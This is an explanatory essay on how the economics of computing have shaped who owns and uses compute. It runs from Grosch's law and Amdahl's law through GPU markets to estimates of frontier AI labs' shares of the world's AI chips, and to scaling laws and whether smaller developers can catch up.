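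For machines introduced between 1963 and 1967, Knight found that performance rose with cost to the power 2.5 in scientific work and 3.1 in commercial work. The Shape of Code's *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers* (2016) reanalysed his data, got about 2.9 for both, and concluded that Grosch's law, which sets the exponent at 2, had broken down. The higher exponents mean that large machines were even better value than the law predicted. The reanalysis could not reproduce Knight's scientific result for the earlier machines, finding an exponent of 3.56 where he had 1.92. The exact exponent is therefore doubtful, but every estimate indicates large economies of scale.

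By the 1980s the results had changed. Ein-Dor (1985), in *Grosch's law re-revisited*, grouped computers by size and power and found that the law seemed to hold within each group but not between groups. A mainframe buyer could still get more computing power per dollar from a bigger mainframe, but a much smaller kind of machine might be better value than either. A follow-up, *Comments on "Grosch's law re-revisited"*, found that the relationship differed between classes of machine and that the law no longer applied to minicomputers, the mid-sized machines that many departments and laboratories bought.

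Mendelson (1987), in *Economies of scale in computing*, went further and found no economies of scale, so that twice the money bought twice the power. One reason for such disagreement is that sorting machines into groups can create the appearance of scale economies. Suppose price is exactly proportional to power, but the performance tests are inaccurate. Within a group of similar machines, much of the measured variation in power is then error unrelated to price. The fitted line of price against power is therefore too flat, as if extra power cost less than it does.

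*Grosch's Law* (1988), a letter from an economist to the journal that had published both papers, argued that Mendelson's reasoning was circular because he had started from a model with constant returns. Such a model can fairly test whether a statistical method finds economies of scale where none exist, but it can't establish that real computers had none. According to The Shape of Code, the public data after Knight are too sparse to settle the matter. The disagreement matters less for the question of who buys computers, because Ein-Dor and Mendelson agreed that the law failed across the whole range of machines, and a buyer could choose from that whole range.

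### Microprocessors

A microprocessor puts a computer's central processor on a single chip. A manufacturer can spread its design cost over millions of copies, while mainframe makers had only hundreds of sales over which to spread theirs. Economies of scale in making computers came to favour small machines sold in large numbers, and makers needed many buyers to recover their costs. According to the Shape of Code, microprocessors had replaced other kinds of processor by the early 1990s. People who had once rented time on a shared machine could own a computer.

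Grosch was not persuaded. In Computerwoche's *Grosch's Law Revisited*, written about 25 years after he proposed the law, he argued that a $5,000 desktop machine would soon run out of numbers to process. Once its owner had added disks, memory, printers and software, it would cost more than $5,000, and the law would apply again. He was right that a processor is only part of a system, but the other parts also became cheap when manufacturers began to make them by the million.

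Within a chip, the relationship between size and speed is nearly the reverse of Grosch's law. Fred Pollack, an engineer at Intel, observed that a processor's performance rises roughly with the square root of its complexity. Doubling a processor's area makes it about 1.4 times as fast, while using the same area for two of the original processors doubles the total speed, provided the work can be divided between them.

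### Why joined processors fall short

Often it can't all be divided. Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl set out in 1967, gives the speed-up from N processors when a fraction s of the work has to run in sequence:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

Suppose a job takes one processor 100 hours, and five of those hours consist of steps that each need the result of the one before. Ten processors finish in 14.5 hours, a hundred in just under six, and a thousand in about five hours and six minutes. The last 900 processors save only 51 minutes, and adding more can never make the job over twenty times as fast as it was on one processor.

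The limit applies to a job of fixed size. In 1988 John Gustafson pointed out that people with bigger machines usually take on bigger problems. Suppose a hundred processors run a larger problem for 100 hours, of which the sequential part still takes five. One processor would need 9,505 hours to do the same work. Returns to extra processors therefore depend on whether their owner has more work that can run in parallel. A company that serves thousands of separate customers has plenty, because one customer's request need not wait for another's.

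Amdahl's formula also leaves out communication. Processors working on one problem have to exchange results and wait for the slowest to finish. Ten processors form 45 possible pairs and a thousand form almost half a million, so designers avoid wiring every pair together, but the connections they do need are expensive. *Computer History*, a page on a personal website, estimates that communication between processors took 30–50% of hardware spending in the highly parallel machines of the mid-1990s. At 40%, a $10 million machine would contain $6 million of other hardware, while ten unconnected $1 million machines could contain nearly $10 million. Customers paid the difference only if they had problems too large for a small machine, as developers who train today's largest AI models do.

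### Gamers, scientists and miners

Graphics chips suit parallel work unusually well because drawing a picture requires similar arithmetic for millions of points, most of which can be calculated separately. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) estimates that manufacturers were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, mainly for video games.

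For a gamer, the returns on buying more graphics cards diminish about as steeply as they can, because the first card makes the game playable and a second adds little or nothing. Even a rich gamer had no reason to buy a thousand cards, so manufacturers needed tens of millions of customers. The market was about as wide as one for processors could be, without anyone having to limit how much large buyers could take.

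Scientists found that the same chips could simulate molecules and weather, and in 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, software that made this much easier. Consumer hardware had become cheap for such work. According to a list of computing costs from Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, a billion calculations a second cost $43 million on a Cray supercomputer in 1984, 22 cents on a Sony PlayStation in 2013 and 8 cents on a cheap PC with an AMD graphics card by 2015. A laboratory with a small budget could buy the same cards as a national research centre, though not as many.

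Cryptocurrency miners also bought graphics cards, which they used to compete for newly issued coins. A miner's expected reward was proportional to its share of all the computing done. For a miner with a tiny share, the thousandth card earned as much as the first, so its exponent was close to 1. When coin prices rose in 2017 and again in 2021, miners bought cards in bulk, and many gamers could not find one at the normal price. Diminishing returns among gamers had kept cards spread across many buyers only while gamers were the main bidders.

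Even so, no miner took the whole supply. Two likely reasons are that a large miner's extra cards reduced the reward per card for everyone, including itself, and that cheap electricity was limited at any one site. The boom in mining with graphics cards ended in September 2022, when Ethereum, the main currency mined this way, stopped rewarding miners.

Machine learning began as another small use of the same cards. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto used two gaming cards to train AlexNet, the image-recognition system that set off the boom in neural networks. Gamers had largely paid for the hardware's development. As demand from AI grew, Nvidia designed separate chips for data centres, with more memory and faster connections, at prices gamers would not pay. Second Thoughts notes that the factories could switch to the new designs fairly easily. Because gamers did not buy the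 new chips, the market for advanced chips lost the buyers whose returns diminished fastest.

### Cloud computing

Amazon began renting out computers by the hour in 2006, and other large companies followed. Cloud computing revived much of the old idea of computing as a utility, but Grosch's law didn't apply, because cloud data centres use many ordinary processors rather than one giant one. According to the Shape of Code, the economies of scale in today's large systems come from bulk discounts and from spreading fixed costs.

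Sharing also reduces idle time. Suppose thirty firms each need 100 computers for one day a month, on different days. If each firm buys its own, they need 3,000 computers in total, but a cloud company could serve them all with 100. Cheap internet connections and standard software had by then removed many of the obstacles Selwyn described. Ownership became more concentrated, but the number of users grew because a start-up could rent a single machine for an afternoon.

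Returns to concentration have changed before. They were strongly increasing in Knight's data but became roughly constant or worse once microprocessors arrived, and the number of people who owned computers rose accordingly. That change in returns took decades and concerned how much compute a dollar buys. The forecast that a few labs will outbid everyone else concerns how much a buyer can earn from compute, which could rise for large users even if they paid the same price per chip as everyone else.

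The mainframe era is also weak evidence that increasing returns lead to a single dominant user. By the late 1960s, brokers were selling companies' spare computer time, because many owners had more capacity than they needed. A lab that can use every extra chip productively in research would have no spare computer time to sell.

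## Who uses the world's AI chips now

At the end of 2025, the leading labs probably weren't running most of the world's advanced chips, as they would have been if they were already outbidding everyone else. Epoch AI's May 2026 estimates for that date put OpenAI's share of the AI compute in operation at 10–15%, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share at 15–20%, and the combined share of the five best-supplied labs at less than half.

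These percentages depend on a world total that nobody knows exactly. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates such totals from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports, and most of its figures could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Its totals include chips that have been retired or are not yet installed. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if chips take one quarter to go from sale to use, and about 12 million if they take two.

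In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates for each of the five labs. The table shows them beside Epoch AI's rougher estimates for a year earlier, which come from its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). SpaceXAI is the former xAI, now part of SpaceX.

| Lab | H100-equivalents, end of 2024 | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% range for 2025 | Share of 16 million running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
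| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |
| All five | 1.47 million | 6.13 million | | 38% |

If only 12 million were running, the five labs' 6.13 million would be 51% of the total. But a longer delay would also mean that fewer of Google's and Meta's chips were running, which would bring the labs' share back down to about 47%. If 16 million were running and all five labs were at the top of their ranges, their share would be 55%. The May estimate of "probably under half" still looks right, though a majority is possible.

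### How good the estimates are

The figure for OpenAI is among the most reliable because the company has disclosed that its data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts that power into chips by assuming that OpenAI's new chips each year were the same mix of models that Nvidia was selling. As a check, it divided OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud spending of $16.3 billion by chip rental prices at the time and got 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.74 million in the table. The main doubt is whether the 1.9 gigawatts covers only computing equipment or the whole building, including cooling. Epoch AI gives a 10% chance that it covers the whole building, in which case the estimate would fall to just over a million.

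The main source on Anthropic's computing capacity is a competitor, OpenAI, which told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts, nearly three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. But Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025. Two things could explain the gap: Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, and it relies heavily on Amazon's and Google's chips, which are cheaper than Nvidia's. Some physical evidence supports the 1.4-gigawatt figure. Amazon's campus in Indiana, reportedly built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Anthropic rented many more chips elsewhere.

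Like Dylan Patel, Epoch AI counts the chips that cloud partners use to run Anthropic's models as Anthropic's, because Anthropic pays for them. It leaves out the chips that Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models, because before 2026 OpenAI didn't pay for them and booked only 20% of the revenue. Including them could raise OpenAI's figure by up to a quarter.

### Why Google and Meta own more than their labs use

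The five largest hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Ownership was thus much more concentrated than use, and the companies ranked differently on the two measures. Google owned about a quarter of all the compute sold, roughly three times as much as OpenAI rented, but its DeepMind lab may have had slightly less than OpenAI.

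According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, hyperscalers rent their chips to customers, supply them to their own AI labs, and use them to run AI features in other products. It is unclear which of these uses takes the most chips.

For Google, the calculation starts from about 5 million H100-equivalents owned, of which perhaps 3.4 million were running. Google's finance chief has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to the cloud business. Some of that half still belongs to DeepMind, because it includes businesses' use of DeepMind's Gemini models. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind accounted for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the half that Google kept for itself. DeepMind's overall share is then:

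0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

This gives just under 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The estimate depends heavily on the two guesses, and DeepMind's true share could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds.

Meta had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents running. Epoch AI assigns roughly half of them, plus a small amount of rented compute, to Meta Superintelligence Labs, but calls this split "pretty rough". The estimate rests partly on analysts' remarks in mid-2025 that 50–60% of Meta's GPUs ran recommendation systems, and Meta shifted towards frontier AI later that year.

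If we credited both labs with every running chip their parent companies own, the five labs' share would rise from 38% to 54%. They would then seem to account for more than half already, but we would be double-counting the chips that Google rents to Anthropic.

### What the other chips do

About 10 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 were used outside the five labs. The best-documented use is in recommendation systems, which choose the posts, videos and advertisements people see. At Meta and Google, these systems are now large transformers, as chatbots are. If Epoch AI's guesses are right, Meta's recommenders and Google's internal compute outside DeepMind together came to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, a tenth of the world's running compute and nearly as much as OpenAI had. Google's part also covers translation, maps, self-driving cars and other services.

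These users can afford to bid high. Meta earns more than $200 billion a year from advertising. Epoch AI notes that Meta credited AI recommendations with much of a 5% rise in time spent on Facebook and a 30% rise in time spent on Instagram videos. But these gains come from the whole system, so they don't measure what Meta would earn from one more chip. If its returns diminish quickly, Meta may sell or rent out capacity long before it would consider switching the recommenders off. SemiAnalysis believes the returns from making recommenders larger are still attractive.

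The remaining 8 million or so, about half of what was running, is much harder to divide up by user, and Epoch AI doesn't attempt a full breakdown. It includes chips used by smaller AI developers, by the model-building teams at Microsoft and Amazon, and by companies in China, where about 10% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. It also includes the chips Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models.

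Cloud customers who run open-weight models also use some of these chips. Dylan Patel said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026 that anyone could rent a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips, download the weights of the Chinese model Kimi, sell its output and earn more than the rent. Small buyers will stay in the market as long as they earn more from such models than they pay in rent.

Other chips generate images, video and sound, or run models for biology and robotics, fields that have benefited from the same transformer design. These uses are hard to separate from frontier AI because the frontier labs also make image and video models. Epoch AI has no fixed rule for whether such work counts as frontier AI.

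Labs' share of compute also doesn't show how much of the work is for other companies. The trading firm Jane Street is one of Anthropic's biggest customers, according to Patel, and Meta was once rumoured to provide as much as 10% of Anthropic's business. The chips that answer their requests count as Anthropic's. When a bank stops running its own model and buys answers from a lab instead, the labs' share rises even though the bank is doing the same work.

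### How fast the labs' share is growing

The five labs' combined compute grew about 4.2-fold during 2025, while the world's stock of sold chips roughly tripled. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute grew nearly fivefold. Part of Anthropic's apparent growth may come from a change of method, because Epoch AI estimated its 2024 compute from spending and its 2025 compute from power. OpenAI's more consistent disclosures imply that its compute roughly quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025.

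Epoch AI uses a deliberately simple example to illustrate where this could lead. Suppose that two labs start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple what they have every year, while the world's total triples. Their share after t years is:

share = 20% × (4/3)^t

The labs' share of the world's compute doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. If the example starts at the end of 2025, the labs add three times their existing compute in 2026, or 60% of the original world total. The world adds twice its existing compute, or 200% of that total, so the labs would have to take 30% of the new supply that year.

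| Year | Two labs' share of that year's new compute | Two labs' share of all compute at year's end |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30% | 27% |
| 2027 | 40% | 36% |
| 2028 | 53% | 47% |
| 2029 | 71% | 63% |
| 2030 | 95% | 84% |

In 2031 they would need 126% of the new supply, so the example can't continue beyond its fifth year. By the end of that fifth year, other users would still have nearly fifty times as much compute as they started with, because the world total would have grown 243-fold.

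More recent growth figures are lower for both the labs and the world. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. According to Epoch AI, the compute the world adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

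New chips deliver about 30% more compute for the money each year, but chip rents had also risen by about 30% in early 2026, so compute may grow roughly as fast as spending. If the two labs' compute grew 3.5-fold a year and the world's 2.5-fold, their share would double in about two years, slightly sooner than in Epoch AI's example.

Shares calculated from end-of-2025 data are already well out of date. In the third quarter of 2026, Google's chip partner Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to about 2 million H100s, more than OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025.

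### Two other forecasts

Dylan Patel bases his estimates on trends and on contracts the labs have already signed. He expects OpenAI and Anthropic to take about 30% of the compute added in 2026 and 40–50% of the compute added in 2027, almost exactly what Epoch AI's example implies. He expects them to control most of the world's usable compute by the end of 2028, while their share in the example is 47% at that point.

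Patel expects the world to add 30 gigawatts of AI chips in 2026, 50 in 2027 and about 70 in 2028. On his percentages, the two labs would get 9 gigawatts in 2026 and around 22 in 2027. To hold half of the 150 gigawatts added over the three years, they would need about 44 of the 70 added in 2028, or 62%. That share would be higher if the total included the older chips that other companies own.

He has a partial answer. The labs' chips are mostly new, and the newest do three to five times as much per watt as the previous generation, so a lab's share of usable compute can be well above its share of gigawatts. Epoch AI similarly found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity measured in H100-equivalents grew only 2.6-fold. But a buyer's share of the total is an average of its shares of each year's additions. If the labs took less than half of the additions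 in every year up to 2027, they can hold a majority of the total in 2028 only by taking more than half of that year's additions, however efficient the chips are.

The earliest of the three forecasts, Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), is a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*. Dean expected the world's stock of AI chips, measured in H100-equivalents, to grow 2.25-fold a year and reach 100 million by the end of 2027. Better chips would contribute a factor of 1.35 a year and higher production 1.65, with production limited by advanced packaging and high-speed memory. He expected the leading company's stock to grow 3.4-fold a year and make up 15–20% of the total, using OpenAI as an illustration.

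Dean's forecast has been close so far. He projected a stock of 18 million by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI later estimated 20 million. He also projected that the leading company would have a 9% share around the end of that year, and OpenAI's 1.74 million is about 9% of Epoch AI's estimate.

Dean's breakdown for the end of 2027 gives OpenAI 20% and Anthropic 11%. Their combined 31% is not far from the 36% in Epoch AI's example, even though Dean assumed slower growth for both the labs and the world. He differs more from Patel on the other labs. Dean gave xAI 12%, Google's frontier work 16% and Meta's 6%, so five companies would share about 65% and no two would dominate. He assumed that xAI would keep all its chips for itself, and that Google would use 90% of its chips for frontier AI and Meta 80%. SpaceX has since leased a large share of its chips to Anthropic and Google, which fits Patel's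 forecast better.

### What could stop the trend

The labs' share of the world's compute rises only while their compute grows faster than the total supply, which gets harder as the share increases. At 20%, they can quadruple their compute by taking less than a third of what the world adds. Once they use most of the supply, they can't grow much faster than it does. Dean expected limits on silicon wafer production to cut the yearly growth in chip output from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold after 2027. With chips still improving at the same rate, total compute would then grow by about 70% a year, and labs that held 36% of it couldn't quadruple their compute again even if they bought every new chip.

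Money may run out before factory capacity does. Epoch AI expected yearly capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world's output. Hyperscalers have been raising their spending by about 70% a year. At that rate, $1 trillion would grow to more than $8 trillion by 2030. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that the five largest hyperscalers were on course to spend more on capital projects in the third quarter than their businesses brought in. They would then need savings or outside money to continue spending at that pace.

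If the labs already used nearly all the compute and still wanted to quadruple it every year, capital spending would have to more than double annually, even as chips got cheaper. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI made the economy grow much faster. Dwarkesh Patel made a similar estimate in the interview, close to $10 trillion a year by the end of 2030, and wondered whether society would allow that much spending.

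A slowdown in spending wouldn't necessarily spread chips more widely. The stock of chips would keep growing for years even if spending stayed flat. Labs with fast-growing revenue could still gain share by taking over compute that others now use, as Anthropic did when it leased SpaceX's first large data centre. But much of the existing supply is under long contracts, so the labs would have to buy out other tenants or wait for their leases to end.

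Dylan Patel's forecast also depends on owners being willing to sell compute. He thinks the two labs would need 70–80% of the new supply in 2028 to reach 100 gigawatts between them. He is unsure whether Google, Meta and Amazon would sell them enough for that, and he doesn't think the labs could get it at anything near current prices. The labs' higher earnings per megawatt depend on selling models that are clearly better than their competitors'. In August 2026 both labs were holding back their strongest models over safety concerns. Patel warned that if this continued, cheaper rivals would catch up with the models on sale and the labs would lose some of their ability to outbid other buyers.

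## How much better models get with more compute

How quickly cheaper rivals catch up depends partly on how much a lab's extra compute improves its models. Researchers usually track this improvement by the drop in a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text.

### The scaling law

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. As Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. The loss would be 0.69 if the model always gave the right token a probability of one half, and 1.39 if it always gave it one quarter.

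In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula to their losses:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model is, because nobody can predict every next word with certainty. The other two terms make up the reducible loss. One shrinks as the model grows and the other as it trains on more tokens.

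Two years later Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI recovered much of the data from a chart in the DeepMind paper and found that the published formula fitted it badly. Their own estimate was:

loss = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2085 / D^0.366

Training takes about 6 × N × D operations. If a developer splits its compute optimally between model size and text, the reducible loss is proportional to compute to the power −αβ/(α+β), which is −0.178 on these figures. Ten times as much compute therefore cuts the reducible loss by about a third (10^(−0.178) ≈ 0.66). Halving the reducible loss takes nearly 50 times as much compute.

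Suppose a lab trains a model on 1,000 chips and reaches a reducible loss of 0.30. With 10,000 chips the loss would be 0.20, and with 100,000 it would be 0.13. The first 9,000 extra chips would cut the loss by 0.10 and the next 90,000 by 0.07, so each chip in the second purchase would lower the loss about a fifteenth as much as each chip in the first.

These returns diminish faster than in any of the earlier auctions. If a buyer's income rose in proportion to the fall in its model's loss, a buyer four times as productive as its rival would hold only about three times as many chips. A buyer facing a hundred equal rivals would need to be more than 200 times as productive as each of them to hold half the supply. If customers paid for lower loss alone, a few labs would find it very hard to outbid everyone else.

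Hoffmann's models were small by today's standards, and the formula describes only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, a model learns from the results of its own attempts at tasks. This stage teaches models to solve science problems and write code, which is much of what customers pay for, but loss does not depend on it, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan, who is chief science officer at Anthropic, still considers loss a good forecast of how strong a model will be after pretraining.

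### Why meek models might catch up

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach and colleagues use a law of this kind, with an exponent of 0.155, to compare two developers that each spend $1,000 on training in the first year. The small one, whose models they call meek, keeps spending $1,000 a year, while the leader multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year. For both, hardware does 1.4 times as much per dollar each year, and methods get 2.8 times as much out of each operation. The small developer's effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) therefore grows about 3.9-fold a year, and the leader's grows 14-fold.

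The table applies these growth rates. It shows each developer's reducible loss as a percentage of what both had at the start.

| Years after the start | Leader's yearly spending | Small developer's reducible loss | Leader's reducible loss | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 35% | 13% | 22 |
| 10 | $336 million | 12% | 2% | 10 |
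| 15 | $195 billion | 4% | 0.2% | 4 |

The gap peaks a little over three years after the start and then shrinks, even though the leader outspends the small developer by a growing multiple. By the tenth year, the leader has so little reducible loss left that further spending gains it almost nothing, while the small developer still has room to improve. With the much lower exponent that OpenAI researchers estimated in 2020, the peak would come after about ten years.

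Small developers catch up in the model mainly because they get the leader's methods for free; diminishing returns alone aren't enough. If the small developer got no benefit from better hardware or methods, its loss would never fall, and the gap would keep widening towards 100 points. If it could buy better hardware but the leader kept its methods secret, the gap would peak at about 65 points after nearly six years and would still be 58 points after ten.

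The model also assumes that every developer trains its AI to predict the same fixed body of human text. Prediction error on that text can only fall so far, so a leader eventually runs out of things to learn. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their result holds when AI systems learn from data they generate themselves or from tasks chosen to suit their current abilities. A leader near the limit on human text could move to a new kind of training, where more compute might again bring large gains.

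Someone who only wants to run a good model catches up much faster than someone who wants to train one. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the cost of running a model of given quality falls by a factor of nine each year, the slowest of the estimates they considered. At that rate, a user with a fixed budget can run steadily larger models until they can afford the best one. In their data, models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had moved closer to the best model on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. But when they compared models by number of parameters, a rough guide to training compute, the results were inconclusive, and the gap seemed to be constant or growing. So the data support convergence between users better than convergence between developers.

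### Falling behind while the gap shrinks

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, expect leaders to stay ahead even when everyone has the same hardware and methods. They separate two effects of cheaper and more efficient training. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given level of performance. Training a program to classify ImageNet images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and only $5 by 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model, so the largest spenders also improve and continue to discover new abilities first.

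The two accounts are compatible, because a small developer can close the gap in loss while falling further behind in time. After ten years in the table, the small developer has as much effective compute as the leader had after 5.2 years, so it is 4.8 years behind, and this lag grows by almost six months every year. But by then each year of the leader's progress reduces loss so little that a lag of nearly five years leaves a smaller gap in loss than a lag of a year and a half did near the start.

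Whether buyers care about the gap or the lag depends on what they use a model for. Pilz and colleagues contrast programs that read handwritten digits, which have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, with models used in trading or law, where being slightly better than a rival can bring far higher earnings. A leader may also keep its customers after losing its technical advantage, for instance because its product becomes more useful as more people join it.

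### Small drops in loss and large gains in ability

The main objection to the Meek Models argument is that a small drop in loss can greatly increase what a model can do. Suppose a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish the task 37% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will finish it 90% of the time, even though users would hardly notice the difference on any single step.

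Gundlach and colleagues tested a version of this objection by requiring several correct answers in a row on a benchmark. The leader kept its advantage longer when a task required more answers, but still lost it eventually. They also calculated how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts better, accepting a 5% chance of error. The observer would need about 27 tokens if the models' losses differ by 0.1 and about 2,650 if they differ by 0.001. They take this increase as a sign that models are becoming indistinguishable. But 2,650 tokens fill only a few pages, and an AI agent can process far more during one long task, so even a tiny difference in loss might affect its work.

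OpenAI's measurements show that models can improve a great deal while their loss changes little. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the losses of the company's models after pretraining, measured on code from its own codebase that the models had not seen. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce breakthroughs in mathematics. These losses mean that the models typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively. The drop from 0.91 to 0.76 may not have caused the breakthroughs, because OpenAI had also changed how it trained models after pretraining.

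The losses also aren't enough to calculate how much effective compute OpenAI needed, because nobody knows the irreducible loss for this code. If it is 0.6, the reducible loss fell by almost half between GPT-4 and the later model, which would take about 40 times as much effective compute under the re-estimated law. If it is 0.3, the reducible loss fell by a quarter, which would take about five times as much.

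Large gains in ability don't by themselves mean increasing returns to compute. Suppose a model's chance of a mistake at each step falls in proportion to its reducible loss. The longest task it can finish in half its attempts then becomes about 1.5 times as long with every tenfold increase in compute, a returns exponent of only 0.178. Income would show increasing returns to compute only if it rose faster than the 5.6th power of task length, so a task twice as long would need to be worth almost 50 times as much.

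Returns could still increase over short stretches if an ability appears suddenly at a certain loss. A lab just short of that point would value its next chips very highly, like the earlier buyer that had not yet reached the minimum useful scale. However, labs can't predict where these points are. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when losses reach about 0.68 to 0.70, but Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's reply that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A lab may bet on reaching such a point, but it can't calculate what the extra chips are worth.

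### More compute or better methods?

METR, a research group that tests AI models, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. Public models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that they had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026 on new and harder tasks, mostly in software. METR estimates that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

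If mistakes fell only in proportion to reducible loss, going from one-hour tasks to 27-hour tasks would take about 100 million times as much effective compute. The leader in the Meek Models example would increase its effective compute only about 80-fold in the same twenty months. Either mistakes fall much faster than loss does, or developers have found ways to help models complete longer tasks while barely changing loss.

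OpenAI's history gives evidence of such methods. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts GPT-4's time horizon at about three and a half minutes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6's at 12 hours, twice the estimate for GPT-5.2, which implies about six hours for GPT-5.2. The time horizon of OpenAI's models thus grew about a hundredfold from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, yet the two models' losses after pretraining differed little. Don't Worry About the Vase infers that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

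Both measurements have weaknesses. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its chart may not correct for this. OpenAI also acknowledges testing the models on a small amount of code, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. The other measurement, a hundredfold gain in time horizon, may exaggerate the progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold gain.

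Individual time horizons are also very uncertain. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 is as wide as 5 to 66 hours because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks in the set. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that a systematic error could change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The rapid growth is therefore better established than the figure of 27 hours.

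Even after these corrections, the gains are hard to explain by larger training runs alone. Kaplan writes that better methods have accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that were the best available at the time. Kaplan says that public estimates of their training compute have usually been too high. In the figures that Gundlach and colleagues use for 2010 to 2022, each year compute grew fivefold and methods improved 2.8-fold, so compute contributed more than methods. Kaplan's account suggests that this has since reversed.

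He nevertheless calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because developers need it to find and test new methods. Some of the improvement that seems to come from better methods also comes from using more compute outside pretraining. Reinforcement learning needs many attempts at each task, and a reasoning model uses more chip time for each answer. A lab could therefore use many more chips without making its pretraining runs larger.

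OpenAI's pretraining loss has recently fallen faster, though one might expect diminishing returns to flatten it. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Even with diminishing returns to compute, loss can fall faster over time if effective compute starts to grow faster. OpenAI plotted loss against date, so its chart can't show whether larger runs or better methods caused the change. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training compute instead.

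### Why labs can't put all their chips into one run

In each step of training, the chips must process a batch of text, exchange results and adjust the model's parameters before they can start the next step. A lab with ten times as many chips can give each one a tenth as much text per step, but as with Amdahl's law, the time spent exchanging results limits the gain. If a step takes ten seconds of calculation and two of communication, ten times as many chips reduce it from twelve seconds to three at best, which makes the run four times as fast.

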